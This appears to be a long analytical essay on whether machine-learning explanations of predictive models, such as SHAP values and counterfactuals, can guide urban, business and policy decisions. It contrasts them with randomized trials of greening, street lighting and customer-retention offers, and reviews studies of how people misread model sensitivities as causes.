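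Branas and colleagues also sent ethnographers to watch two small areas, and their notes suggest how a vacant lot might matter. Drug sellers preferred to work in front of empty properties because residents chased them away from occupied houses. They also parked cars containing guns beside vacant lots, where they could keep the cars in view. If restoring a lot brings neighbours outside, the sellers lose a convenient spot. The restoration would then have a real effect, but one that has little to do with how green the lot looks in a photograph.

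The street-image model that Tang and Law tested also gave higher safety scores to streets with added greenery and, less certainly, to streets without litter. That agreement is only suggestive, because the model estimates how safe a street looks to people viewing pictures, while the police record crimes. Perception and crime can change by very different amounts. Near greened lots in Philadelphia, interviewees' reports of a lot of crime in the area fell by 37% and their reports of staying indoors for safety reasons fell by 58%, while recorded crime fell by 4.2%. The pattern reversed in neighbourhoods below the poverty line, where gun assaults fell most but only one of six survey answers changed significantly after greening, partly because those estimates were very imprecise.

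### Light towers in New York

Repaired lamps lowered the model's safety score on average, though the drop may be due to chance. But *Reducing Crime Through Environmental Design* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) reports that in a randomized trial, New York public housing developments with brighter lighting had fewer serious crimes outdoors at night.

The police department listed 80 developments with high crime and a need for light. Chalfin and colleagues paired similar developments and randomly chose one from each pair to receive lights. They dropped one pair after its comparison development received lights anyway, which left 39 developments in each group. The city placed 397 temporary light towers in the treated developments from March to August 2016. Each development got two towers, and a second lottery distributed the other 319.

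That second lottery was a response to the shortage of places. More than 80,000 people lived in the study areas, but a typical treated development had recorded only 3.6 serious outdoor crimes at night over the same six months in earlier years. A few incidents either way could swing such a count by half. The plain comparison of treated and untreated developments gave a 12% reduction with a standard error of 19 percentage points, which is compatible with crime falling by half or rising by a quarter. Varying the number of towers at random gave Chalfin and colleagues more to work with. Among the 39 treated developments they estimated

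log(crimes) = β × log(towers per city block) + controls,

and found β = −0.89, with a standard error of 0.34. They report this as a 59% reduction, since e^−0.89 is 0.41. Strictly, that is the reduction that goes with multiplying the number of towers by e, or about 2.7. Doubling them would imply a reduction of 46%. Every development in this regression had some towers, so the figure also isn't a direct comparison between towers and no towers.

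Several checks support the result. Dropping any one development hardly changed it. When Chalfin and colleagues assigned each untreated development the lighting dose that its treated partner had drawn, these hypothetical doses had no significant relation to crime.

Crime may have moved to darker streets nearby. The estimate for the area within 550 feet of the developments was a 1% reduction, but it was so imprecise that crime there could have more than doubled or fallen by more than half. Chalfin and colleagues therefore counted crimes in the developments and the surrounding area together, which gave a 36% reduction that they treat as a lower bound. Its standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0% to 59%, so the evidence for a net benefit is weaker than the 36% figure alone suggests.

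Chalfin and colleagues cite a review of thirteen older British and American studies, without random assignment, in which better lighting was associated with 27% less crime. But cities choose where to put lamps, often in response to crime, and a 1997 report to Congress had concluded that "we can have very little confidence that improved lighting prevents crime." The trial makes it more likely that the older pattern reflected a real effect of lighting. It does not confirm the 27% figure, which came from other lights, crimes and places.

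The disagreement with the image model may come from the editing method. Tang and Law's instructions to the image generator forbade relighting the whole scene, so a repaired lamp could change the lamp's appearance without brightening the street. Most street photographs are also taken in daylight. The trial measured crime after dark, so its result is weak evidence about whether a lamp in a daytime picture should look reassuring. Still, a city that used the model to decide which changes to test in a trial would probably have discarded lighting.

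The towers also gave far more light than ordinary street lamps, about 600,000 lumens each against 5,000 to 35,000 for a standard lamp (Mitre-Becerril, Tahamont and colleagues, 2022, *Can Deterrence Persist?*). They were tall, ran on diesel and needed refuelling every day. Residents and potential offenders may have taken them as a sign that the authorities were watching, and a permanent lamp might not have that effect.

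The city had planned to remove the towers after six months but kept them for at least three years because residents supported them. Mitre-Becerril and colleagues used the extra time to test whether the effect wore off as people got used to the light. The effect weakened only modestly, and arrests did not eventually rise.

### Customers at risk of leaving

Companies can run randomized trials far more cheaply than cities can, and their results are relevant to the problem of using predicted risk to choose whom to help, which came up earlier with the Wisconsin dropout system. Phone companies commonly train a model to find the customers most likely to leave, then send them an offer. This assumes that the customers most likely to leave are also the ones an offer will persuade.

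In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) tested the assumption with two field experiments, which the American Marketing Association describes in *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*. A mobile phone company in the Middle East texted customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up their accounts. A membership organization in North America added a gift to its renewal letter. Both organizations chose the recipients at random.

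Randomly assigning offers lets a researcher evaluate targeting rules that the company never used. For any rule, the researcher finds the customers it would have selected and compares those who got the offer with those who did not. Suppose that 60% of the riskiest customers leave without an offer and 59% leave with one, while in a medium-risk group the figures are 30% and 20%. A thousand offers would keep 10 customers in the riskiest group and 100 in the medium-risk group, so targeting the riskiest customers would be the wrong choice even if the company's model predicted departures perfectly.

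Ascarza used random forests to estimate how much the offer would change each customer's chance of leaving. Analysis of the experiments' data after the fact showed that selecting customers by this estimate instead of by risk would have reduced the share who left by a further 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, sending the offer to the riskiest customers made more of them leave. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* reports two more field experiments in which ranking customers by the financial gain from contacting them led to more profitable campaigns than competing models did.

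An offer can fail for reasons that a risk model cannot capture. Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* describes an earlier trial by Ascarza, Raghuram Iyengar and Martin Schleicher with 65,000 mobile customers in South America. The company encouraged some customers to switch to plans that better suited their usage. Over the next three months, 10% of the customers who got a recommendation left, against 6% of those who did not, even though a more suitable plan should give people less reason to leave. The researchers think the message prompted people to reconsider a contract they had been renewing out of habit.

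The result also appears outside phone companies. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) analyses a trial with more than 53,000 college students, which tested reminders to renew financial aid applications. In one year, the reminders raised early filing by 6.4 percentage points from a baseline of 37%. Targeting the students least likely to file was detrimental, and the best targets were students with intermediate chances of filing. Reminding the half of the students chosen by the best rule would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everybody, compared with 50% for a random half.

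### Beyond the trial sites

The New York towers cost about $5.0 million for six months. Chalfin and colleagues estimate that permanent lighting would cost each development about $200,000 a year and prevent crimes worth $770,000, provided the effect lasts. Greening is much cheaper, at around $5 per square metre initially and $0.50 a year for upkeep. The survey *The Impact of Green Space on Violent Crime in Urban Environments* suggests that researchers have tested gardens and greened lots more often than other kinds of green space partly because they cost less. Trials therefore tend to cover changes that a contractor can make in weeks. Researchers are unlikely to randomly assign motorways or Georgian terraces, though both affect a model's predictions for a street.

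Like a natural experiment, a trial measures an effect in one setting. The New York developments were in the trial because they had high crime, and well-lit streets with little crime have less to gain from more lighting. Conditions differed even within Philadelphia. Nearly everyone the ethnographers interviewed in the poorer of two areas welcomed the greening, but some residents of the other, which was developing rapidly, were hostile to it in a dispute that also involved renovations and property taxes.

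Branas and colleagues found no significant displacement of crime to the streets around the treated lots, but displacement is hard to rule out when a study covers few places. Lighting may also affect crime a block away. Mitre-Becerril and colleagues describe a study of street-light failures in Chicago in which robberies rose on the surrounding blocks but not on the block where the lights failed.

Branas and colleagues suggest that extending the treatment to all of Philadelphia could prevent more than 350 shootings a year. They base this on the 29% figure, which applies to poor neighbourhoods and assumes that lots stay in their intended condition. The calculation also assumes that the effect per lot would be the same if every lot were restored. If drug sellers move from restored lots to distant unrestored ones, the trial overstates the citywide benefit, because sellers may stay where they are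 once every lot is restored. If sellers give up when no good spots are left, the trial understates it. A larger trial of the same kind would not solve this problem, because it would still compare treated and untreated places in the same city. Any change that reaches both cancels out, much as a shift in the whole housing market drops out of Banzhaf's direct price effect.

Neither trial measured house prices. Branas and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which property taxes near greened lots stayed the same or fell, so an official who greens lots to raise property values could make the neighbourhood safer without achieving that goal.

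## How readers, researchers and agencies interpret such results

Few cities test the changes they make, so an official who mistakes a model's sensitivity for a causal effect may never find out. The harm depends on how people use the result. A researcher may recommend a change based on it, an agency may use the figure in its own calculations, or a city may make the change and measure what happens. Evidence that one of these has happened doesn't show that the others have, since officials may never read a recommendation published in a journal.

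### Experiments on readers

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, asked 93 people in the UK and Ireland to advise a hypothetical friend who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors. Some plausibly raise pay, such as an advanced degree. Others are more likely to result from high pay, such as renting a penthouse. Owning an office plant has no obvious connection with pay.

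A control group heard nothing about AI. Another group heard that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining participants heard the same prediction and a counterfactual explanation for each factor, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. For example, if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000. The system was fictional, and Tešić and Hahn wrote the explanations.

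Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, whether they would expect employees with an office plant to earn more and whether they would recommend that Tom get one in the hope of raising his salary. The first rating measures belief that plants predict higher salaries, and the second measures belief that plants cause them. A second experiment with 271 people repeated the first and showed half of them a warning note.

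| Comparison | Belief that the factor predicts salary | Willingness to recommend the change |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, against no mention of AI | Higher in both experiments | Higher only in the larger experiment |
| Prediction with explanations, against prediction alone | No significant difference in either | Higher in both |
| Explanations with the note, against explanations alone | No significant difference | Lower |

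Hearing that an AI system used a factor was enough to make people think that factor was a better predictor. The explanations did not significantly strengthen that belief, but they made people more willing to tell Tom to act. The groups did not differ significantly on the degree or the choice between public and private sector, probably because people already thought those changes would help. The difference came from the other seven factors, including the plant.

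In the first experiment, group membership accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the ratings, so Tešić and Hahn nearly tripled the sample. An adviser also loses nothing by recommending an office plant, so someone who only faintly suspected that it might help could reasonably give it a middling score. And a real system would be unlikely to tell Tom that any one of nine changes, including the plant, would have reversed its prediction. The experiments show that the wording of an explanation can shift causal beliefs, but they provide little evidence of how far a real explanation would shift them.

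The note stated that "AI systems learn correlations in data", that the factors need not cause higher salaries, and that the explanations described those correlations. It brought recommendations down to about the level of the group that had seen only the prediction. Versions of the note for the other groups had no significant effect, so it doesn't seem to have made everyone more cautious. But participants saw the note on its own page and again before the questions. In a journal article, the equivalent sentence usually appears near the end, under limitations, where it probably has less effect.

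Counterfactual explanations have some value for understanding a system. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) gave 127 people a simulated app that judges whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. Participants judged 40 cases with feedback and then 40 without. Some read counterfactual explanations, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of five. Others read causal explanations, such as that John was over the limit because he drank five units, and a control group read only that he was over the limit. Participants answered correctly 63.6% of the time with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% in the control group. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was significant. Yet people trusted the app considerably more after counterfactual explanations than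 after causal ones, with average trust scores of 26.2 and 20.2, compared with 23.1 in the control group.

The app used a standard formula for blood alcohol, so its explanations were also roughly right about the world. John really would have had less alcohol in his blood after three units. The sentence about Tom's office plant has the same form, so readers cannot tell from the wording which one is safe to act on. Some of the app's explanations were still useless as advice. For example, participants read that Mary would have been under the limit if she had weighed 80 kg instead of 75.

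*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better use of a model when it is simple and they can see how it works. In a series of preregistered experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The number of features varied, and some participants could see how the model worked while others saw only its output. People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following it when it was right. Transparency also made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The experiments tested judgments of the estimates, not causal beliefs, but they give little reason to expect that printing a coefficient table will protect readers from misusing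 the model.

People also tend to overrate what they have learned from an explanation. Chromik et al. (2021) showed SHAP explanations of a lending model to 40 people without technical training and asked them to rate how well they understood the model. Their ratings fell after the researchers tested their understanding.

### Professionals and their prior beliefs

Most of these participants were members of the public, who do not plan streets. Professionals know more about their subject, but their existing beliefs can also interfere with how they read an explanation. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) bases this argument on psychological research showing that people impose a causal story on data, usually one with a few prominent causes. A SHAP chart looks like such a story because it lists features with positive and negative contributions. Readers may then judge the prediction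 by whether the chart fits what they already believed about causes.

The same research group tested this in a field experiment at a public employment service, where counsellors used an XGBoost model to judge which jobseekers risked long-term unemployment. One group of counsellors also received SHAP explanations. They made worse decisions when the explanation showed a feature that conflicted with their beliefs. The researchers think the conflict drew the counsellors' attention to that feature and away from other relevant ones. This error differs from the one in the example of Tom's office plant, because the counsellors were not choosing what to change about a jobseeker, but both come from reading a feature's contribution to a prediction as a cause of the outcome.

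Testing whether professionals understand a SHAP value does not show how they will use it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) asked readers, including medical students at UK universities, what a feature's percentage means in an explanation of a patient's predicted risk. The four possible answers included the change in predicted risk if the feature moved to its baseline value and the average predicted risk of patients with the current value. A SHAP percentage is closer to a third option, the feature's importance based on different combinations of the other features. All four options are about the predicted risk, so a student could answer correctly and still assume that treating the top-ranked feature would lower the patient's real risk.

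Alpherts, Ghebreab and colleagues surveyed 51 people for *Perceptive Visual Urban Analytics is Not (Yet) Suitable for Municipalities* (2024): 18 computer vision researchers, 14 responsible AI researchers, and 19 employees of the municipalities of Amsterdam and Rotterdam who worked on data science, AI or technology policy. Participants judged three methods for showing which visual elements in Amsterdam street photographs go with high or low house prices. One method finds clusters of similar image patches typical of expensive or cheap streets. Another trains a network to predict the price band and draws a heat map over the parts of the photograph that mattered to the prediction. The third, ProtoPNet, predicts by comparing parts of a photograph with typical examples it has learned.

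Average trust was 5.7 out of 10 for the patches, 4.8 for ProtoPNet and 4.2 for the heat maps. Participants complained that the heat maps highlighted car tyres, lamp posts and the vehicle that carried the camera. Several worried about confirmation bias, because they could not check whether the model had detected what they saw in the highlighted area. The conditions were favourable, since Alpherts and colleagues showed only correct predictions and, for the patches, examples from the training data.

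Survey participants judged whether they would have used the same visual elements themselves and whether it made sense to rely on the AI's decision. The three best-rated explanations showed expensive houses in the city centre, windows of expensive houses, and cheaper flats. These are good clues to price, and an expert can rightly approve of them without thinking that new windows would make a cheap flat expensive. The ratings therefore measure trust in the methods as descriptions of the market. Alpherts and colleagues separately found that the patches often identified a neighbourhood more than a price level, and they argue that a model can exploit visual shortcuts with no causal relation to the outcome. They urge municipalities to hold off on using such methods for policy.

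In another experiment, real estate professionals estimated the listing prices of German apartments, some with the help of predictions that came with explanations. The explanations changed how they weighed information about an apartment and what they believed about how features relate to prices. But people absorbed explanations more readily when these matched their existing beliefs. If the same holds for planners, many of whom already believe that greenery raises prices, a chart showing this would persuade them more easily than a chart showing the opposite.

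### From findings to recommendations

Researchers make the same inference. Wang and colleagues, whose simulations showed that explanations can badly miss the true rule, also reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. They found that 77 of them (about 42.5%) treated the explanations as evidence about the world and not only about the model. In two of their examples, Park and Kim use SHAP to infer which smartphone features customers prefer, and Sánchez-Franco and Rey-Tienda advise hotel managers to plan their services around the factors that SHAP ranks highly.

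The 77 papers probably vary in how much harm their readings could do. Jiang and colleagues, also on the list, infer that customers with large values of a high-ranking feature are more likely to leave. That is a forecast, whereas the advice to hotel managers is sound only if the features are causes. The review covers only business research, and it counts what authors wrote. It does not show that any hotel or phone company followed the advice.

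A street-view study of house prices in Tianjin, separate from the one described earlier, treats a model's sensitivities as causes despite disclaiming causal conclusions. For *Exploration of Differences in Housing Price Determinants Based on Street View Imagery*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) collected average listing prices for 5,100 residential communities and trained a version of XGBoost that fits separate models for different parts of the city. It accounted for 78% of the variation in prices that were not used to train it. They write in the introduction that the study "does not claim causal conclusions", and acknowledge under limitations that prices may influence streets and that investment in infrastructure may influence both.

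Zhou and colleagues make a causal claim when they write that green coverage "strongly boosts property prices", based on its average SHAP values. They found that the SHAP values for enclosure (how strongly buildings and trees frame a street) jump once the enclosure score reaches about 0.66 and turn negative around 0.70. From patterns like this, they conclude that policymakers should set an "optimal design range" for each part of the city. They also write that "governments and decision-makers should prioritize the design of street quality" within a 15-minute walk of homes.

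Like the other Tianjin study, this one compares different places and does not track any of them through a redesign. The disclaimer in its introduction is accurate, but the section on implications for urban planning gives advice without repeating it. A planner who read only that section would miss the disclaimer.

Glaeser, Kincaid and Naik are more careful in *Computer Vision and Real Estate* (2018), but they too end with a large figure that a reader could misuse. They trained a model to estimate the value of Boston homes from exterior photographs and report that a one standard deviation better appearance is "associated with" a price about $68,000 higher. To measure what foreclosure does to a house, they compared the model's estimates from photographs taken before 2008 and after 2011. The estimates for 1,256 foreclosed homes fell by nearly $9,000 relative to similar homes. They multiplied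 this by almost 8 million foreclosures nationwide to get a loss of more than $70 billion.

Glaeser and colleagues state that the total holds only if the Boston figure applies nationally. It also depends on the model's dollar values being right. The comparison measures how much the houses' appearance worsened, as scored by a model that has learned which visual features go with high prices. If peeling paint partly signals a poor kitchen or a rough street, the estimate for a house whose paint alone deteriorated will fall by more than its price. Glaeser and colleagues tested whether the measure responds to real changes, and found that estimates rose by $16,000 on average after owners got permits for remodelling. This supports using the model to detect neglect, but how much neglect lowers a house's price remains uncertain.

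Studies of whole countries can introduce causal language with a single verb. In *Forecasting House Prices*, Kohlscheen (2025) trained a random forest on annual house-price growth in 13 advanced countries. For 2015 to 2019, which the training data did not cover, its typical error was 44% smaller than that of a linear regression on the same variables, a strong forecasting result. But Kohlscheen, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements who writes in a personal capacity, says the article identifies the factors that "drove" house prices, ranks them by Shapley values, and offers the method as an addition to policymakers' toolkit.

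Household credit growth ranks third, after recent price growth and the ratio of prices to rents. A central bank can't use this ranking to estimate how much prices would slow if it restricted lending, because people also borrow more when they expect prices to rise. Kohlscheen measures credit a year before prices, but this doesn't remove the problem, since the expectations come before the borrowing. Kohlscheen does not recommend restricting credit, so readers who treat the ranking as causal would be making that inference themselves.

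Researchers can give useful advice without treating a model's sensitivities as causes, as Xiao Han does in *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (2026). Han trained a model on 83,359 US census tracts to estimate how far each one lags behind the national median in broadband subscriptions, then used SHAP values to group the tracts. The groups include poor urban areas, where income and education account for most of the estimated gap, and rural areas with many elderly residents. For the poor urban areas, Han writes that subsidies and training in digital skills "may warrant investigation", and calls for pilot programmes designed to measure causal effects before anyone relies on the match between group and remedy.

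The study also separates choosing which tracts to examine, which is a prediction problem, from choosing remedies. The tenth of tracts with the largest predicted gaps contains 38.0% of the national shortfall, compared with 35.2% for the poorest tenth. The improvement is small, and a government already has survey figures for subscriptions in each tract, so the groups are the study's main contribution. Han is less cautious in one place, calling the federal programme's focus on infrastructure "well-suited" to the rural group although the model contains no data on where networks exist.

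The SHAP software's documentation includes the article about the subscription company, which Dillon wrote with colleagues including Scott Lundberg, the creator of SHAP. They warn that it is tempting to assume that tools like SHAP also identify what decision makers should change. The review of business papers did not examine whether authors who have read the article write differently.

### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

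Some researchers accept all of this but still defend explanations, because a model can reveal patterns that nobody has thought to look for, which researchers can then test. They think the mistake is treating those patterns as causes without testing them.

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan developed a procedure for using predictive models to generate hypotheses. They studied judges in North Carolina who decide whether to jail defendants before trial. A neural network given only the defendants' mug shots accounted for up to half of the variation in the judges' decisions that any of their models could predict. Something in the faces was therefore correlated with the decisions, but the network's predictions did not identify what it was.

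To find out what in a face the model was using to predict jail, Ludwig and Mullainathan used a second network to generate artificial faces and altered each one in the direction that raised the predicted chance of jail. This is the same kind of sensitivity as for street photographs, except that the output is a picture a person can look at. When they asked people to describe the difference between pairs of these faces, people said that one looked better groomed. Other people then rated real mug shots for grooming, and judges had jailed the well-groomed defendants less often, even after the analysis allowed for demographics and charges. When Ludwig and Mullainathan removed the part that grooming explained and repeated the procedure, people noticed a second feature, a heavier face.

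The procedure produced a hypothesis that other researchers can test and might not have thought of. But grooming may not influence judges at all. A defendant who looks neat may have been sober when arrested or may have family who can help, and the judge may learn this in court. An experiment that varies only the photograph could separate these explanations, although it would probably use volunteers rather than judges deciding real cases.

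This defence covers the studies of streets only if tests follow. It fits Tang and Law's edited photographs well, because tests on people are meant to come next. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that future work use natural experiments, but they recommend design ranges to governments without waiting for that work. Cities also have limited budgets for testing hypotheses. The New York and Philadelphia trials each covered only one or two types of change, so a city that tests the top item on a model's list will leave most of the others untested. If the ranking is misleading, the city can waste the one trial it can afford.

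### Agencies that use the figures

Government economists have used slopes from hedonic regressions in official calculations for decades, under written rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets out its rules in *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, a handbook for weighing a regulation's benefits against its costs. The EPA accepts hedonic studies of house prices as evidence of willingness to pay. It treats the slope as the value of a small change and warns that valuing a large change requires more information about demand, as Rosen's theory implies.

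In 2020, Kelly Bishop and seven co-authors published best practices for such studies. They advise analysts to define a housing market and period in which a single price function plausibly holds, measure the amenity as buyers perceive it, look for variation in the amenity that is unrelated to other neighbourhood features, and explain when a price change can represent willingness to pay. An analyst following this advice with the Tianjin data would have to stop at the search for unrelated variation, because the data contain none.

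The EPA's most consequential hedonic figure comes from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $740 more a year. Ten thousand workers in the riskier job together receive an extra $7.4 million for one additional expected death, so economists say these workers value a statistical life at $7.4 million. That figure, in 2006 dollars, is the EPA's long-standing central estimate. It is based on 26 studies, of which 21 compare wages and five ask people directly what they would pay for lower risk. The agency has multiplied it by the number of deaths a rule would prevent, and preventing deaths has accounted for most of the estimated benefits of air pollution rules.

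The value of a statistical life has the usual weaknesses of a hedonic slope. Dangerous jobs often pay badly for other reasons, and the workers who take them may mind danger less than most people. Many of the people cleaner air protects are also elderly and no longer work. The economists who estimate the figure know these problems and publish ranges and corrections. An official who uses it is therefore better informed than one who relies on a neural network's gradient, which may come with no account of what it leaves out.

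After a rule takes effect, the agency can check whether the air became cleaner and, with more difficulty, whether fewer people died, but it can never observe what people would have paid. If the true value were half or twice $7.4 million, some rules would have been unjustified or too weak, and no later measurement would reveal it. Later measurement can't check values inferred from house prices either, even after a natural experiment such as Chay and Greenstone's has corrected the slope.

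### Advice to people selling a house

The American property website Zillow has given sellers advice based on photographs. In 2018 it published an analysis of more than 135,000 photographs of sold homes, and reported that homes with a black or charcoal front door sold for $6,271 more than predicted from their other characteristics. Newspapers and estate agents repeated the figure as a tip for sellers.

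A front door painted black just before a sale suggests that the owner prepares a house carefully, and perhaps hired a professional to do it. Such an owner has probably also cleared the rooms and repaired the gutters, which a list of bedrooms and floor area does not record. The $6,271 may be mostly the value of that care. Even a small chance that the door itself matters could make the tip worth following, because the seller risks only a tin of paint and an afternoon. A city that replants its streets because of an equally weak figure risks far more.

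In its more recent paint analyses, Zillow instead showed recent and prospective buyers pictures of rooms in different colours and asked how interested they were and what they would offer. Since the company chose the colours, sellers' habits no longer confound the comparison. Stated offers can still differ from real ones, because a survey participant can offer an extra thousand dollars for a dark kitchen without having to pay it. Zillow has not published a trial in which it repainted homes at random and recorded their sale prices.

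### Decisions with measured results

There is no well-documented case of a city or agency changing something because a model's output was sensitive to it, measuring the result, and finding that the change did harm. The documented failures of predictive models are mostly of other kinds, including failures of forecasting. Zillow closed its business of buying and reselling homes in 2021, after writing down the value of its homes by about $304 million, and its chief executive blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices. An outside evaluation cited by Liu and colleagues found that a widely used hospital system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

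The trials of messages to phone customers come closest, because some messages made more customers leave. But the companies had relied on a prediction of risk, or on a sensible-sounding idea about phone plans. They had not picked a feature from a SHAP chart and changed it.

Measured successes also provide little evidence about whether a model's sensitivities are causes. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, which Liu and colleagues describe, a data-guided student advising programme raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. The trial tested the whole programme, including the advisers' time, so it could not show whether the features that predicted trouble were worth changing.

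Giving officials causal estimates does not guarantee that they will use them, and how staff respond to a recommendation can matter as much as the quality of the estimates behind it. Liu and colleagues also describe a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended a programme for each jobseeker based on estimated treatment effects. The caseworkers largely ignored it. In the other employment service, counsellors made worse decisions when an explanation clashed with their beliefs.

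The lack of documented harm is weak evidence that such harm is rare. To document a case, a city would have to record that it acted because of a model's sensitivity, leave comparable streets unchanged, and measure the results without relying on the model's new estimates. Cities plant trees for shade, appearance and drainage as well as property values, so they will seldom record one chart as the reason for a planting scheme. Many of the street-photograph studies are also only a few years old, so any trees planted because of them would still be young.
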